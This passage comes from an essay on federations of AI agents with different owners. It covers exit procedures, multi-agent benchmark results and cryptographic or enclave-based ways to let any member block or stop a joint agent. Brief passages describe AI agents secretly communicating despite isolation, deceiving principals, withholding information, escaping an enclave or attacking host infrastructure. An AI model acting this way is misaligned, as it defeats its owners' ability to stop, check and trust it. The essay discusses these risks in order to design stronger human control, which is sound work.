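The agents communicate through a common interface, such as the existing A2A (Agent-to-Agent) standard. Under A2A, an agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to interact with it. Another agent can then send it a task, follow the task's progress and collect the result. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) explains that neither agent has to reveal its plans, tools or prompts. This helps with exit because Ana and Ben depend only on what Chloe's agent delivers, so another agent that delivers the same thing could replace it.

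*Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes Agora, a protocol for recurring business between agents. The agents negotiate a procedure in ordinary language, write it into a document, and then refer to it by the document's hash. They can renegotiate if circumstances change. Because each agreed procedure is identified by a hash, a member who leaves can see exactly which procedures she was part of.

The members also need a shared record of joint decisions. When an agent writes "we accept", the message alone doesn't show that its principal authorised the deal. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) describes an airline's agent that books hotel rooms after a disruption, within a budget delegated by the airline. The record has to connect the accepted offer to that authority and to an actual reservation. *WeClawArena* (2026), a test environment for agents with different owners, has a strict version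 of this rule, under which the buyer's order, the seller's acceptance and the finance department's approval must all show the same transaction, item, quantity, price and approval number. Ana, Ben and Chloe could agree that no purchase binds the pool without such matching entries. Each should keep a full copy of the record, so that nobody can withhold it.

A federation may also have a coordinator, an agent that divides up the work and combines the results. Its job is difficult because it serves several principals at once. As *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, an action that benefits some principals may harm others, and the agent has to arbitrate.

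### How Chloe leaves

Suppose Chloe decides on a Monday to leave the group. Her agent is writing a report for the group on a shipping company and has carried out half of a joint bond purchase.

Chloe starts by revoking mandates (authority to act for someone else). Her agent has a mandate to make commitments for the group, and the group may have one to make commitments for her. She notes in the shared record that both have ended, except that her agent may finish the bond purchase by Friday. She then has to tell every bank and broker that might still accept an order in her name. This could be difficult because agents can start other agents and delegate tasks to them. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a single action may cross four or five boundaries between systems that have to decide whether to trust each other, and nobody has yet combined the existing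 standards into a workable specification for federations. Chloe should therefore have kept her own list of who has authority to act for her.

Next, the members close all the channels between their agents except one for handing over work. Ana's and Ben's agents stop accepting any other messages from Chloe's, and she changes the keys that let their agents reach hers. She keeps her copy of the record up to that day in case of a dispute.

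Chloe's agent then hands over its tasks. Ben's agent takes the draft report with its sources, and Chloe's agent either finishes the bond purchase on time or passes it to Ana's agent. The last channel closes on Friday. Chloe's share of the pool is calculated separately.

Ana and Ben continue with two agents, but their rules may not suit a group of two. If joint decisions needed two votes out of three, each of them now has a veto. They should have agreed on a way to break ties before anyone left.

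None of these steps requires Ana's or Ben's consent. They can refuse to take over the shipping report, but that costs Chloe nothing.

### What makes a system separable

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon described systems that are easy to separate into parts. He called them nearly decomposable because the interactions within parts are much stronger than the interactions between parts. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) gives the two conditions in his definition. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

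Simon's example was a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions inside them. Heat spreads quickly within a room, so the air there soon reaches one temperature, while the next room may stay colder for days. The rooms eventually affect each other, but only through their average temperatures, regardless of which corner is warmest.

*Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (2025) returns to Simon's parable of two watchmakers. Both make watches with 1,000 parts, and anything unfinished falls apart when its maker is interrupted. One builds each watch in a single run, while the other builds stable pieces of ten parts and then joins them. If the chance of an interruption is 1 percent for each part added, the first watchmaker finishes a run with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. The second finishes a piece with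 probability $0.99^{10}$, or about 90 percent, and loses little when he fails. A member's departure is a similar interruption, and a group of self-sufficient agents loses much less from it than an agent built as a single whole.

In a nearly decomposable federation, Chloe's agent might consult its own notes hundreds of times a day but exchange only a dozen messages with the other agents. It would need the amount of money available in the pool, but not the details of how Ana's agent assessed each share. If Chloe left, she would have to replace only a few inputs from the other agents.

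Weak links can still have large effects over time. Suppose the three agents disagree about what a company is worth, and every day each moves its estimate 1 percent of the way towards the group's average. Nobody would notice the change in a day, but if no new information arrives, only $0.99^{365}$, or about 2.6 percent, of the original disagreement remains after a year. At 0.1 percent a day, 69 percent remains. Chloe's agent could therefore leave in full working order but with the group's opinions instead of its own.

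### How agents grow together

Shared memory is probably the easiest way to lose separability. Three agents keeping separate notes on the same company would duplicate work, so they start a common file. A year later, Chloe's agent has no notes of its own. It can avoid this by saving a private copy of whatever it relies on, which requires only storage.

*SquidAgent* (2026) found that when a coordinator splits a job among several agents, its plan usually includes the obvious dependencies but leaves out naming conventions, formats and general design decisions. If the three agents have always recorded returns before fees and never written that down, Chloe's agent may misread its own history after it leaves.

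Specialised roles are a more serious problem, because they are also one of the main reasons to cooperate. *PublicAgent* (2025) tested a system for analysing public data in which separate agents clarified the question, found the data, analysed it and wrote the report. When the researchers removed the analysis agent and left the coordinator to fill in, judges preferred the full system in 76 to 100 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. Removing the agent that found the data gave similar results. If Chloe's agent does all the research and Ana's does all the trading, Chloe's exit will leave Ana and Ben without their researcher, and Chloe with an agent that hasn't placed a trade in two years.

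The coordinator can become indispensable too. In *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), teams with a coordinator achieved little or nothing when it was removed. If the coordinator belongs to Ana, the others can't easily continue after she leaves, or leave without her cooperation. The members should keep task lists and decisions in the shared record, where a new coordinator can find them, and every member should have an agent that can coordinate.

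A simple coordinator may be good enough. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested web research teams that mixed stronger and weaker models, using models from three companies. For each company's models, strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one.

Members also need to check that the separation they designed works in practice, since METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had been communicating with each other.

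### A removal test

Members can measure how separable the agents are by suspending each one from the federation in turn, perhaps for a week. They record how well the others do without it and how well it does on its own with a small account. A week's investment returns are mostly luck, so the agents' results on a standard set of tasks are a better basis for estimating yearly earnings.

Suppose the tests give these estimates, in units a year:

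| Who is working | At the start | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| All three together | 15 | 17 |
| Ana and Ben without Chloe | 11 | 7 |
| Chloe alone | 2 | 0.5 |

Before the merger, Ana and Ben earned 8 units between them and Chloe earned 2. If Chloe had left at the start, nobody would have been worse off than before the merger. Two years later the federation earns more, but both sides would do worse apart than if they had never merged. They can now correct this, for example by having each agent do all of its own research and trading for one week every month.

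The members should suspend the agents rather than just ask a model what would happen. Lu and colleagues compared the two methods with teams that played PlanCraft, a planning test based on the game Minecraft. The model's predictions were wrong in 30 to 52 percent of cases, usually because it predicted success for a reduced team that failed. More capable models weren't consistently better at predicting the result. A joint agent could therefore be wrong even if it sincerely assures Chloe that she could leave without difficulty.

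Suspending one agent at a time can give a misleading result when two agents do the same work. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which any one of three agents can produce a perfect answer worth 14 points. Removing one agent changes nothing, so each appears worthless. The Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined, gives each of them 14/3, or about 4.7 points. A federation might likewise lose one member without harm and then suffer serious harm when a second leaves. A federation of three can easily test all seven possible groups, from single agents to the full team. A federation of ten would have 1,023 groups, so it would have to limit its tests to each removal of one member and a selection of larger removals.

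The results also depend on what the members measure. Lu and colleagues replaced the model behind a medical system's specialist agent. Diagnoses became slightly less accurate, but the system's score on ethical questions improved. Ana and Ben might similarly find that they earn as much without Chloe's agent, and overlook that it was the only one that objected to dubious deals.

### What separation costs in performance

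Researchers have often compared teams of agents with a single agent. In most of these comparisons, the single agent has all the information and does all the work, so it resembles a fully merged agent. The difference in results therefore gives a rough idea of what a federation gains or loses by keeping its agents separate.

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest of these studies, which in its latest version covers 260 combinations of model, task and architecture. Single agents and teams had the same tools and computing budget. In one kind of team a coordinator directed the other agents, and in another the agents debated as peers. The changes in this table are relative, so the first means success rose from 34.9 to 63.1 percent.

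| Task | One agent | Change with a coordinator | Change with peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in PlanCraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The average effect across all tasks and team types was close to zero (−0.3 percent), but this average is not very informative because individual results varied so much. In PlanCraft, a single agent can craft a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and making the wall. A coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see it. Financial analysis divides much better. One agent read the news, another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the coordinator combined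 their findings.

Managing money involves both kinds of work. Ana, Ben and Chloe could expect to gain from dividing up their research, but they would probably lose from dividing up a series of trades where each depends on the one before.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. This is only a rough guide, since peer agents did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent succeeded 63 percent of the time. The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models succeed more often by themselves, so by this rule they would have less to gain from teamwork on the same tasks.

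Talking takes time as well. A single agent needed 7.2 turns on average, peers 26.1 and a team with a coordinator 27.7.

Members will probably bring agents built on different models, and such a mix seems to suit teams of peers better than teams with a coordinator. In a small trial on web research, mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points below coordinated teams that used only the stronger model. Mixed teams of peers scored 2 points above peer teams that used only the stronger model.

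### Comparisons with equal budgets

A team makes many more calls to a model than one agent answering once, so a fair test must also give the single agent more computation, for instance by letting it answer several times and take a vote. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reanalysed nine studies on this basis. Teams had beaten a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they lost their lead once the single agent could vote among several answers. On average, teams were 4.2 percentage points behind single agents that used voting or had a matched budget. This average may be too pessimistic about teams, because most of the nine studies set out to question their value.

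Individual studies have generally found that teams of agents do no better than a single agent. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking Token Budgets* (2026) found that one agent matched or beat five team designs given the same number of thinking tokens, unless something had impaired the single agent's ability to use the information in front of it. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team only tied with a single agent, at 73.9 percent, even when the team had two to three times the computation. Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, tested debate on ten benchmarks with GPT-4.1. Debate improved results on short programming exercises by 9.67 points, but over all the benchmarks it lowered accuracy by 1.96 points and used 1.39 times as many tokens.

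*CooperBench* (2026) comes closer to a federation, because two coding agents each add a different feature to the same program. They succeeded in 25 percent of tasks, a rate around 50 percent lower than when one agent built both features.

The most worrying results for a federation concern private information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each of five agents four shared clues that pointed to a wrong answer and two clues, held by only some of the agents, that pointed to the right one. The agents rarely mentioned everything they knew, and after a discussion they chose correctly 18.2 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing among the four options. A single agent with all the clues chose correctly 92.5 percent of the time.

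That was a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. But *Consilience* (2026) reports on a similar test, HiddenBench, in which 15 models had the same problem and larger ones weren't reliably better. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), agents with separate data found sensible ways to communicate but still failed to work out the right joint answer.

A federation might reduce this loss by making every agent list its relevant evidence in the shared record before a discussion. But that would reveal more of what each member knows.

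### Where several agents do better

Teams of agents have an advantage in very long tasks, as well as in work that divides naturally, such as financial research. An agent tends to make more mistakes as its context fills up, and a fresh agent starts with a clean one. But handing over the work also causes mistakes. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) works out when a handover is worthwhile. Suppose a fresh agent gets 1 percent of steps wrong, an agent that keeps working eventually gets 5 percent wrong, and each handover adds an error rate of 2 percent. If a new agent takes over at every step, the rate is 1 + 2 = 3 percent, which is better than using one agent throughout if the task is long enough. If a handover added 5 percent, using a new agent at every step would never be better. The paper also cites a case in which researchers completed a task of a million steps without error by giving each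 step to a separate agent.

Using more agents also means using more computation. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of the gain from its multi-agent research system to the extra tokens the system uses. In another project, sixteen agents worked on one program in parallel, but the extra agents were little help once they all ran into the same bug.

This limits how large a federation should be. Kim and colleagues estimate that with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for thinking once there are more than three or four agents. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested software teams of 1 to 32 agents and found that tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents, while total tokens kept rising. They chose eight based on token use alone, so the result doesn't show which team did the best work.

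### Agents with different owners

The agents in these performance tests usually had one owner and one goal, which *SquidAgent* describes as the common setting. The results therefore don't account for conflicts of interest. An agent that forgot to mention a clue in a test might withhold it on purpose in a federation because its principal could profit from it. But agents with different principals also have more reason to check each other's claims, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

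Some newer tests do involve parties with separate interests. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) presents 75 test conversations in which an agent acts for one party while the other presses it for information or concessions. In *WeClawArena*, agents negotiate purchases and must keep their owners' budgets secret. Both tests are closer to trade between strangers than to a partnership, where Chloe's agent would have to share a lot with Ana's and still protect Chloe if she and Ana fell out.

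### Bargaining comes back

A federation brings back the bargaining and monitoring that Wei Dai wanted to avoid by merging. If Ben's agent finds an undervalued company, Ben may prefer to buy the shares himself before telling the other members. The members need rules about who may do that, who pays for unsuccessful research and how to divide the profit, and they have to check that everyone follows them. The number of pairs who might disagree rises from 3 among three members to 45 among ten.

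Suppose the members gain 5 units a year by joining but lose 2 of them to negotiating and checking. If AI could halve that loss, the members would keep 4 units, and a full merger would offer them only 1 more in return for a much harder exit.

Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, argues that AI is already collapsing the costs of finding partners, negotiating and enforcing agreements. He imagines many agents, each faithfully representing one person and keeping that person's information private. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes in more detail how this might work and is more cautious about how soon it could happen.

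In Forethought's sketch of automated negotiation, every member has an AI delegate that learns what she wants and bargains for her. The delegates talk to a neutral mediator that can use confidential information without passing it on. Suppose Chloe would pay up to 0.6 units a year for access to Ana's research, and Ana would accept anything above 0.4. The mediator could propose 0.5 without telling either of them the other's limit. But if Chloe expects this, she may claim that her limit is 0.45 to get a lower price. Forethought accepts that members will sometimes gain by lying to the mediator, because ruling this out would mean giving up many good deals. It hopes for designs in which lying seldom helps.

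An agent's offers can also reveal secrets. *From Conversations to Commitments* found that a fixed rule can control which facts an agent releases, but that the rule stops working when the agent haggles. An airline's counter-offer to one hotel depends on what the other hotels have offered, so the price reveals something about those offers.

Forethought says that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation doesn't exist yet, and that no one knows how to make a delegate pursue its principal's real interests rather than just please her. It recommends starting with small matters. Ana, Ben and Chloe could let their delegates decide who researches which company, but negotiate the terms of exit themselves.

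Enforcement could become cheaper too. An AI auditor might read all of Chloe's trading records, tell the others only whether she had traded against the pool, and then delete the data. If they disagreed about the result, an AI arbitrator could settle the matter at low cost, with an appeal to humans. Forethought considers the auditor technically difficult and thinks today's systems can't deal reliably with conflicting evidence about real-world events or prove that they are neutral. Cheap, confidential agreements would also help people who want to fix prices, which is a temptation for a group of investors.

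Forethought's "charter tech" would be a program that reads a group's charter, predicts how members might behave under it, looks for ways to abuse it and suggests safer wording. Suppose the charter says that Chloe's exit takes effect when her agent has no open tasks. The program might flag that the coordinator could keep her in the federation indefinitely by assigning her agent new tasks. The members could then add a rule that an agent receives no new tasks after its principal gives notice.

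Using a program to find loopholes in the draft seems more practical than automated arbitration, because the members can judge its suggestions before they sign. But such a program also helps anyone who wants to exploit the loopholes. If only Ana had a good one, she could find the clause about open tasks and say nothing, so all three should run the same program on the draft and share the results.

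## Splitting the keys so that any member can end shared control

The charter of Ana, Ben and Chloe's federation may require Chloe's approval before a large trade binds the pool. But a written rule can't stop the joint agent from sending an order to the bank. The members can enforce the rule by splitting the keys the agent needs, so that it can act only when enough members take part. This arrangement, called split control, works in closer mergers as well as federations.

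### Blocking, stopping and leaving

Split control can let Chloe block an action, stop the joint agent, or leave with something usable. These are separate powers, though people often assume that having one means having the others.

A member with the power to block can refuse a particular loan while the agent carries on with everything else, whereas the power to stop the agent lets her halt all its activity at once, for instance because she suspects it of deceiving her. Neither power lets her take anything back. When a couple's bank account requires both signatures, either of them can block a payment, but neither can withdraw half the money alone.

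To leave, Chloe needs an agent, assets and authority that work without the others' signatures.

### One signature from several people

A bank can accept orders by digital signature. The account holder has a secret key that produces signatures, and the bank has a matching public key that can only check them. With a threshold signature, members each hold a share of the secret key, and several of them can jointly produce an ordinary signature without assembling the key. Unlike in escrow, where Chloe ends up with the whole key, each share stays with its holder, so the members have to cooperate again for every new order.

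Using the small numbers from the escrow example again, suppose the secret key is 7. The public key is the remainder when $2^7$ is divided by 47, which is 34. Ana's share of the secret is 4, Ben's is 9 and Chloe's is 17. They add up to 30, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 23. In practice, the members pick their shares first, so nobody learns the total.

To sign an order, each member picks a new random number, say 3, 4 and 6, and publishes 2 raised to that power. The product of the published numbers leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 47. Everyone then computes a hash of the order and this product, which gives, say, 2. Each member multiplies their share by 2 and adds their random number:

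$$3 + 2 \times 4 = 11, \qquad 4 + 2 \times 9 = 22, \qquad 6 + 2 \times 17 = 40.$$

The total is 73, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 23. The signature consists of the 14 and the 4. The bank checks that $2^4$ and 14 × 34² leave the same remainder when divided by 47, and both leave 16.

If Chloe refuses, Ana and Ben lack a number that they can't work out and, with keys of realistic size, have no practical chance of guessing. The members can also choose a lower threshold, such as two of three. They then hold points on a curve, as the custodians do in escrow, and multiply their contributions by fixed weights before adding them. Either way, the bank receives one ordinary signature and needn't know how many people produced it.

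### What a veto costs

If signing requires all the shares, every member has a veto, but every absence also blocks the agent. If ten members are each available 99 percent of the time, all ten are available $0.99^{10}$, or 90.4 percent, of the time, so the agent can't act for a total of about 35 days a year.

| Shares needed | Time the agent can act | Refusals that block it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 90.4% | 1 |
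| 9 of 10 | 99.6% | 2 |
| 8 of 10 | 99.99% | 3 |

Lowering the threshold by one keeps the agent running nearly all the time, but Chloe then needs an ally to block anything.

Permanently losing a share is worse than having a member absent. If each of the ten members has a 1 percent chance of losing a share each year, the joint key has a nearly 10 percent chance of becoming unusable each year. The cryptologists who lost a third of their election key could vote again, as Schneier reported, but members whose money depends on the joint key can't start again so easily.

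Members can avoid most of the delay by approving in advance. Once a week, all ten might sign a mandate that allows trades up to a certain size, so each needs to be available only briefly. *Mandato* (2026) describes software that enforces such mandates. The software compares each action an agent attempts with the signed mandate, then permits it, refers it to a person or refuses it. No language model takes part in the decision, so a joint agent can't get past the check by arguing.

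### What a stop costs

Suppose any one of the ten members may stop the agent, and each does so by mistake with probability 2 percent a year. A mistaken stop then happens in

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

of years. That sounds bad, but the cost depends on how long each stop lasts. The members make 0.2 mistaken stops a year on average. If it takes them two days to notice a mistake and restart the agent, they lose 0.4 days a year, compared with 35 days when every action needs all ten signatures. An individual right to stop is therefore much cheaper than an individual veto over everything, provided that restarting is easy.

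The value of a member's right to stop the agent depends on the rule for restarting it. Chloe has a permanent veto if the agent can't restart without her, but her stop achieves nothing if Ana and Ben can restart it at once. A fixed waiting period, such as a week, gives Chloe time to investigate or to start leaving, and Ana and Ben can then restart the agent without her assets.

A stop also has to reach everyone who accepts the agent's orders. In *Mandato*'s design, the member signs a revocation, and the software distributes it to every point where the agent's actions are checked. A checking point refuses all actions if its list of revocations is too old. The joint agent therefore can't keep itself running by cutting the connection, although an ordinary network fault would also stop it.

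The law may still hold Chloe to deals that the agent makes after she revokes its authority. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), under common law a principal who has presented an AI agent as authorised remains bound to anyone who deals with it in good faith and hasn't heard of the revocation. An agent with thousands of counterparties can make many such deals before they hear of it. Chloe is safer if her contracts state from the start that an order without a current joint signature doesn't bind her.

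### Splitting the weights

Dividing the signing key protects the money, but if the joint agent runs on Ana's computers, it can still research shares and write emails for Ana after Chloe has withdrawn. To let any member stop the agent completely, the group has to divide the model as well.

Members can split control of the agent by secret-sharing each weight. Suppose Ana holds 12 and Chloe holds 18 as shares of a weight of 7. The shares add up to 30, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 23. If the input is 3, Ana computes 12 × 3 = 36, which leaves a remainder of 13, and Chloe computes 18 × 3 = 54, which leaves 8. Their remainders add up to 21, which is 7 × 3, and neither has learned the weight.

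That was easy because both knew the input. After the first layer, the inputs are secret too, and Ana and Chloe each hold a share of them. The product then includes Ana's share of the weight times Chloe's share of the input, which neither can compute alone, so they have to exchange disguised messages. A model with 7 billion weights needs billions of such products for every token, and some other steps take even more messages.

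The result is very slow. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that PUMA, the first such system to run a 7-billion-parameter model, needed about five minutes per token. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) gives 200 seconds for PUMA and 832 seconds for a two-party system called BumbleBee, both from 2023. At five minutes per token, a 200-token answer takes nearly 17 hours. PUMA also assumes that all three parties follow the rules, which Chloe can't count on if she is leaving because she distrusts the others.

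Network delays explain only part of this slowdown. *Federated Inference* (2026) tested small neural networks on a laptop, with no messages between computers, and secret-shared computation was still about 50 to 200 times slower than ordinary computation.

Smaller models are more manageable. With *FuseFSS* (2026), two servers took 3.0 seconds to run 128 tokens through BERT-large, a model with about 340 million parameters that processes text but doesn't generate it. Each run used up about 37 gigabytes of fresh key material. It may also be enough to protect a small part of a larger model. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm* leaves the base model public and encrypts only the small set of weights added by fine-tuning. It took 1.61 seconds per token when processing 1,000 tokens together. For Chloe, this would mean that Ana could still run the public model after a stop, but not the part that the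 members had trained together.

### Secure hardware that needs everyone's approval

Secure hardware is a much faster way to share control of a model. An enclave is a protected area of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so even the computer's owner can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* how outsiders can trust what happens inside. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key. When an enclave starts, the chip uses that key to sign a hash of all the software in it. Chloe can build the same software from its published source code, compute the hash herself, and send her data only if the hashes match.

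The members could use this to let any one of them stop the joint model. They encrypt the model, divide the key among themselves, and agree on a program that accepts the shares only inside the enclave. The program requires a new approval from each member every day and shuts down if one is missing. The chip creates the key for the enclave's memory at startup and destroys it at shutdown, so no readable copy of the model remains there. To restart the model, the members would have to supply their shares again.

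Whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off, and Trask, Messing and colleagues describe this as the host's only special privilege. If Ana hosts the joint agent, she can stop it whatever the charter says. She could do so just when Chloe needs the agent to hand over her accounts, so anything Chloe needs in order to leave should also be kept outside the enclave.

Recent measurements indicate that this protection slows models far less than secret-sharing their weights does. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with protection on and off. With protection on, a well-configured system generated 1 to 3 percent less text in the same time, while standard software without adjustments generated 30 to 40 percent less. Most of the slowdown came from encrypting the traffic to and between the graphics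 chips, which themselves calculated as fast as before. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that requests on the older H100 chip took about 21 percent longer with one model and 27 to 30 percent longer with another.

Members without a protected graphics chip would have to use an ordinary processor. In *SpliTEE* (2026), a processor was 13 times slower than an unprotected graphics chip without an enclave and 14 times slower with one. Checking the software adds little time. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), computing the fingerprint of a model with 7 to 9 billion parameters took about a minute and was done only once. Hardware attestation then added about 0.1 percent to the running time.

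| Method | Model size | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Secret-shared weights, three parties (PUMA) | 7 billion | 200 to 300 seconds per token |
| Secret-shared weights, two parties (BumbleBee) | 7 billion | 832 seconds per token |
| Enclave without a graphics chip | 3 and 4 billion | 14 times slower than a graphics chip |
| Enclave with an H100 | 7 and 30 billion | Requests take 21 to 30% longer |
| Enclave with B200s, well configured | Up to 229 billion | 1 to 3% less output |

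Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured the protection's overhead but didn't test its security. The protection fails if a chip's secret key leaks, or if the manufacturer and the computer's operator work together against the users. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) wrote that enclaves could ensure that only mutually approved code runs, but that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

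A highly capable joint agent might be a similar threat, attacking from inside the machine. Experts ranked unfinished work on AI security for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), placing hardware enclaves fourth in importance and tamper-resistant modules for storing weights eighth. They ranked research into AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure fifth for cost-effectiveness. Chloe's stop should therefore not depend on the enclave alone. If the bank also requires her signature, an agent that escapes from the enclave still can't spend the pool's money.

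### Two organisations that had to agree

In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined tested shared control with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. The institute wanted to run biology questions through a model without showing them to Anthropic, and Anthropic wanted to keep the model's weights private. Both placed their material in a secure enclave on an H100 GPU and reviewed and signed the code, and the enclave ran only what both had approved. Beers and Toner (2025) say in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that each side could approve or deny every necessary computation, which gave each a veto.

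The test was deliberately small, using GPT-2, which anyone can download, and a dataset of five rows. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which transferring the material and running the code took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants, all on the same call, spent the rest writing, discussing and approving the computation. Beers and Toner say only that running the evaluation took under two hours.

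For Chloe, the approval time matters more than the speed of the hardware. Half an hour is acceptable for an annual audit, but the members can't spend that long on every trade. They would have to approve a program and its limits in advance, and each member would then depend on having understood what the program could do.

OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 trial didn't protect any truly confidential material. A later trial did, as Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Outside evaluators tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private questions. The model ran on Google's cloud, so the evaluators had to trust the chip makers not to help Google read their questions. If Ana ran the joint agent's computers, Ben and Chloe would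 have to trust the chip makers in the same way.

Both trials were short computations that ended once they produced their results. They show that two organisations can agree on code and make a machine run only that code. Neither tested what happens when one side withdraws from a system that has run for years and that the other side depends on.

### A model that nobody can take away

Some designers split a model so that nobody can leave with all of it. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which many contributors train a model together and share the income from it. If one of them could copy the whole model, she could sell access on her own and the others might never recover their costs. So each participant holds only some of the layers, and the system keeps changing the weights to prevent anyone from collecting the rest over time.

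In a simplified example, suppose Ana's layer multiplies its input by 6 and Chloe's multiplies the result by 5, for a combined factor of 30. The system picks a random number, 2, multiplies Ana's weight by it and divides Chloe's by it. They now hold 12 and 2.5, which still multiply to 30. Later it does the same with 4, and they hold 48 and 0.625. If Ana kept her old 12 and obtained Chloe's new 0.625, the two would multiply to 7.5 and the model would give wrong results. The real system does this with large random matrices.

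Long and colleagues estimate that a change every 30 seconds would make the model respond about 3 percent more slowly and need 10 percent more graphics memory. When they combined mismatched layers and tried to repair them by further training, that training took at least 60 percent as much computation as training a new model. They ran all their tests on single machines with models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters, so the overhead could be higher on a real network.

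This design would prevent Ana from secretly keeping a copy of Chloe's contribution and reinstalling it, which is a problem with detachable modules. But although each member owns part of the model, Chloe would leave with only a few layers that are useless by themselves. She also can't block or stop the model, because the system keeps several replicas of each part so that it can carry on when a participant drops out. Long and colleagues warn that the design prevents anyone from inspecting or disabling the weights, which could help people run harmful AI services without fear of a takedown.

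The design also suits large groups better than small ones, because it assumes that any attacker controls only a small fraction of the computers. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each held a third of the layers, Ana and Ben would together have two thirds of a matching model. They would need to replace only Chloe's third, and the 60 percent figure wouldn't apply to them.

### An exit signed in advance

Lightning, a payment network built on Bitcoin, already lets its users leave without anyone's consent. Two people who expect to make frequent payments to each other can open a channel by putting bitcoin into a joint account that needs both signatures. They then keep track of their balances privately. Suppose Ana puts in 6 units and Chloe puts in 4.

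1. Before the money goes in, they prepare a settlement that would pay 6 to Ana and 4 to Chloe. Each gives the other a signed copy. Chloe can complete hers with her own signature whenever she wants, so their money is never locked up without an exit.
2. Each time one of them pays the other, they sign a new settlement with the new balances. Nobody else needs to hear about it, and they pay no fee to the Bitcoin network.
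3. They then cancel the old settlement. Each gives the other a secret that works as a penalty. If Chloe later publishes the old version, Ana can use the secret to take all 10 units.
4. To leave, Chloe publishes the latest settlement. Ana can use her money almost immediately. Chloe has to wait for a period that they agreed on when they opened the channel, often between a day and two weeks, so that Ana has time to check that the settlement is current.

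Either member can veto new payments, but neither can stop the other from withdrawing their own money, because each has already consented to the other's departure. If Ana loses her key or stops answering, Chloe can still get her own money out.

The penalty works only if someone is watching for old settlements. Suppose Chloe has 4 units now but had 6 last month. If she publishes last month's settlement, she gains 2 units if Ana doesn't notice and loses 4 if Ana does. Cheating pays on average only if the chance of going unnoticed is above two thirds. But if Chloe has only 0.1 units left, she has little to lose, and cheating pays on average if the chance of going unnoticed is above 1.7 percent. Lightning software therefore usually makes each side keep a small reserve in the channel. People who are often offline can hire a watchtower, a service that watches for old settlements and responds on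 their behalf.

Leaving also requires a fee, which depends on how busy the Bitcoin network is. A small balance may not be worth recovering when fees are high. In early channels, the two sides fixed the fee when they signed the settlement, so a later rise in fees could delay an exit. Newer channels let the person leaving add to the fee when they exit.

Ana, Ben and Chloe could borrow most of this. Once a month, they could sign instructions to return each member's money and end the joint agent's authority over that member's accounts. Each member would get a copy of the instructions that only they could activate. A bank or other custodian would have to agree to carry them out. The joint pool is harder to settle than a Lightning channel, though, because its value changes even when nobody makes a payment, and the members have to agree on how to divide it. Lightning also returns only money, so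 Chloe would still need a working agent.

### The Parity freeze

In November 2017, an unknown user accidentally locked hundreds of people out of their money. The company Parity offered wallets for ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Many required several signatures, so that no single thief or dishonest partner could empty them. To save on fees, the multi-signature wallets relied on one shared program for almost everything, including withdrawals.

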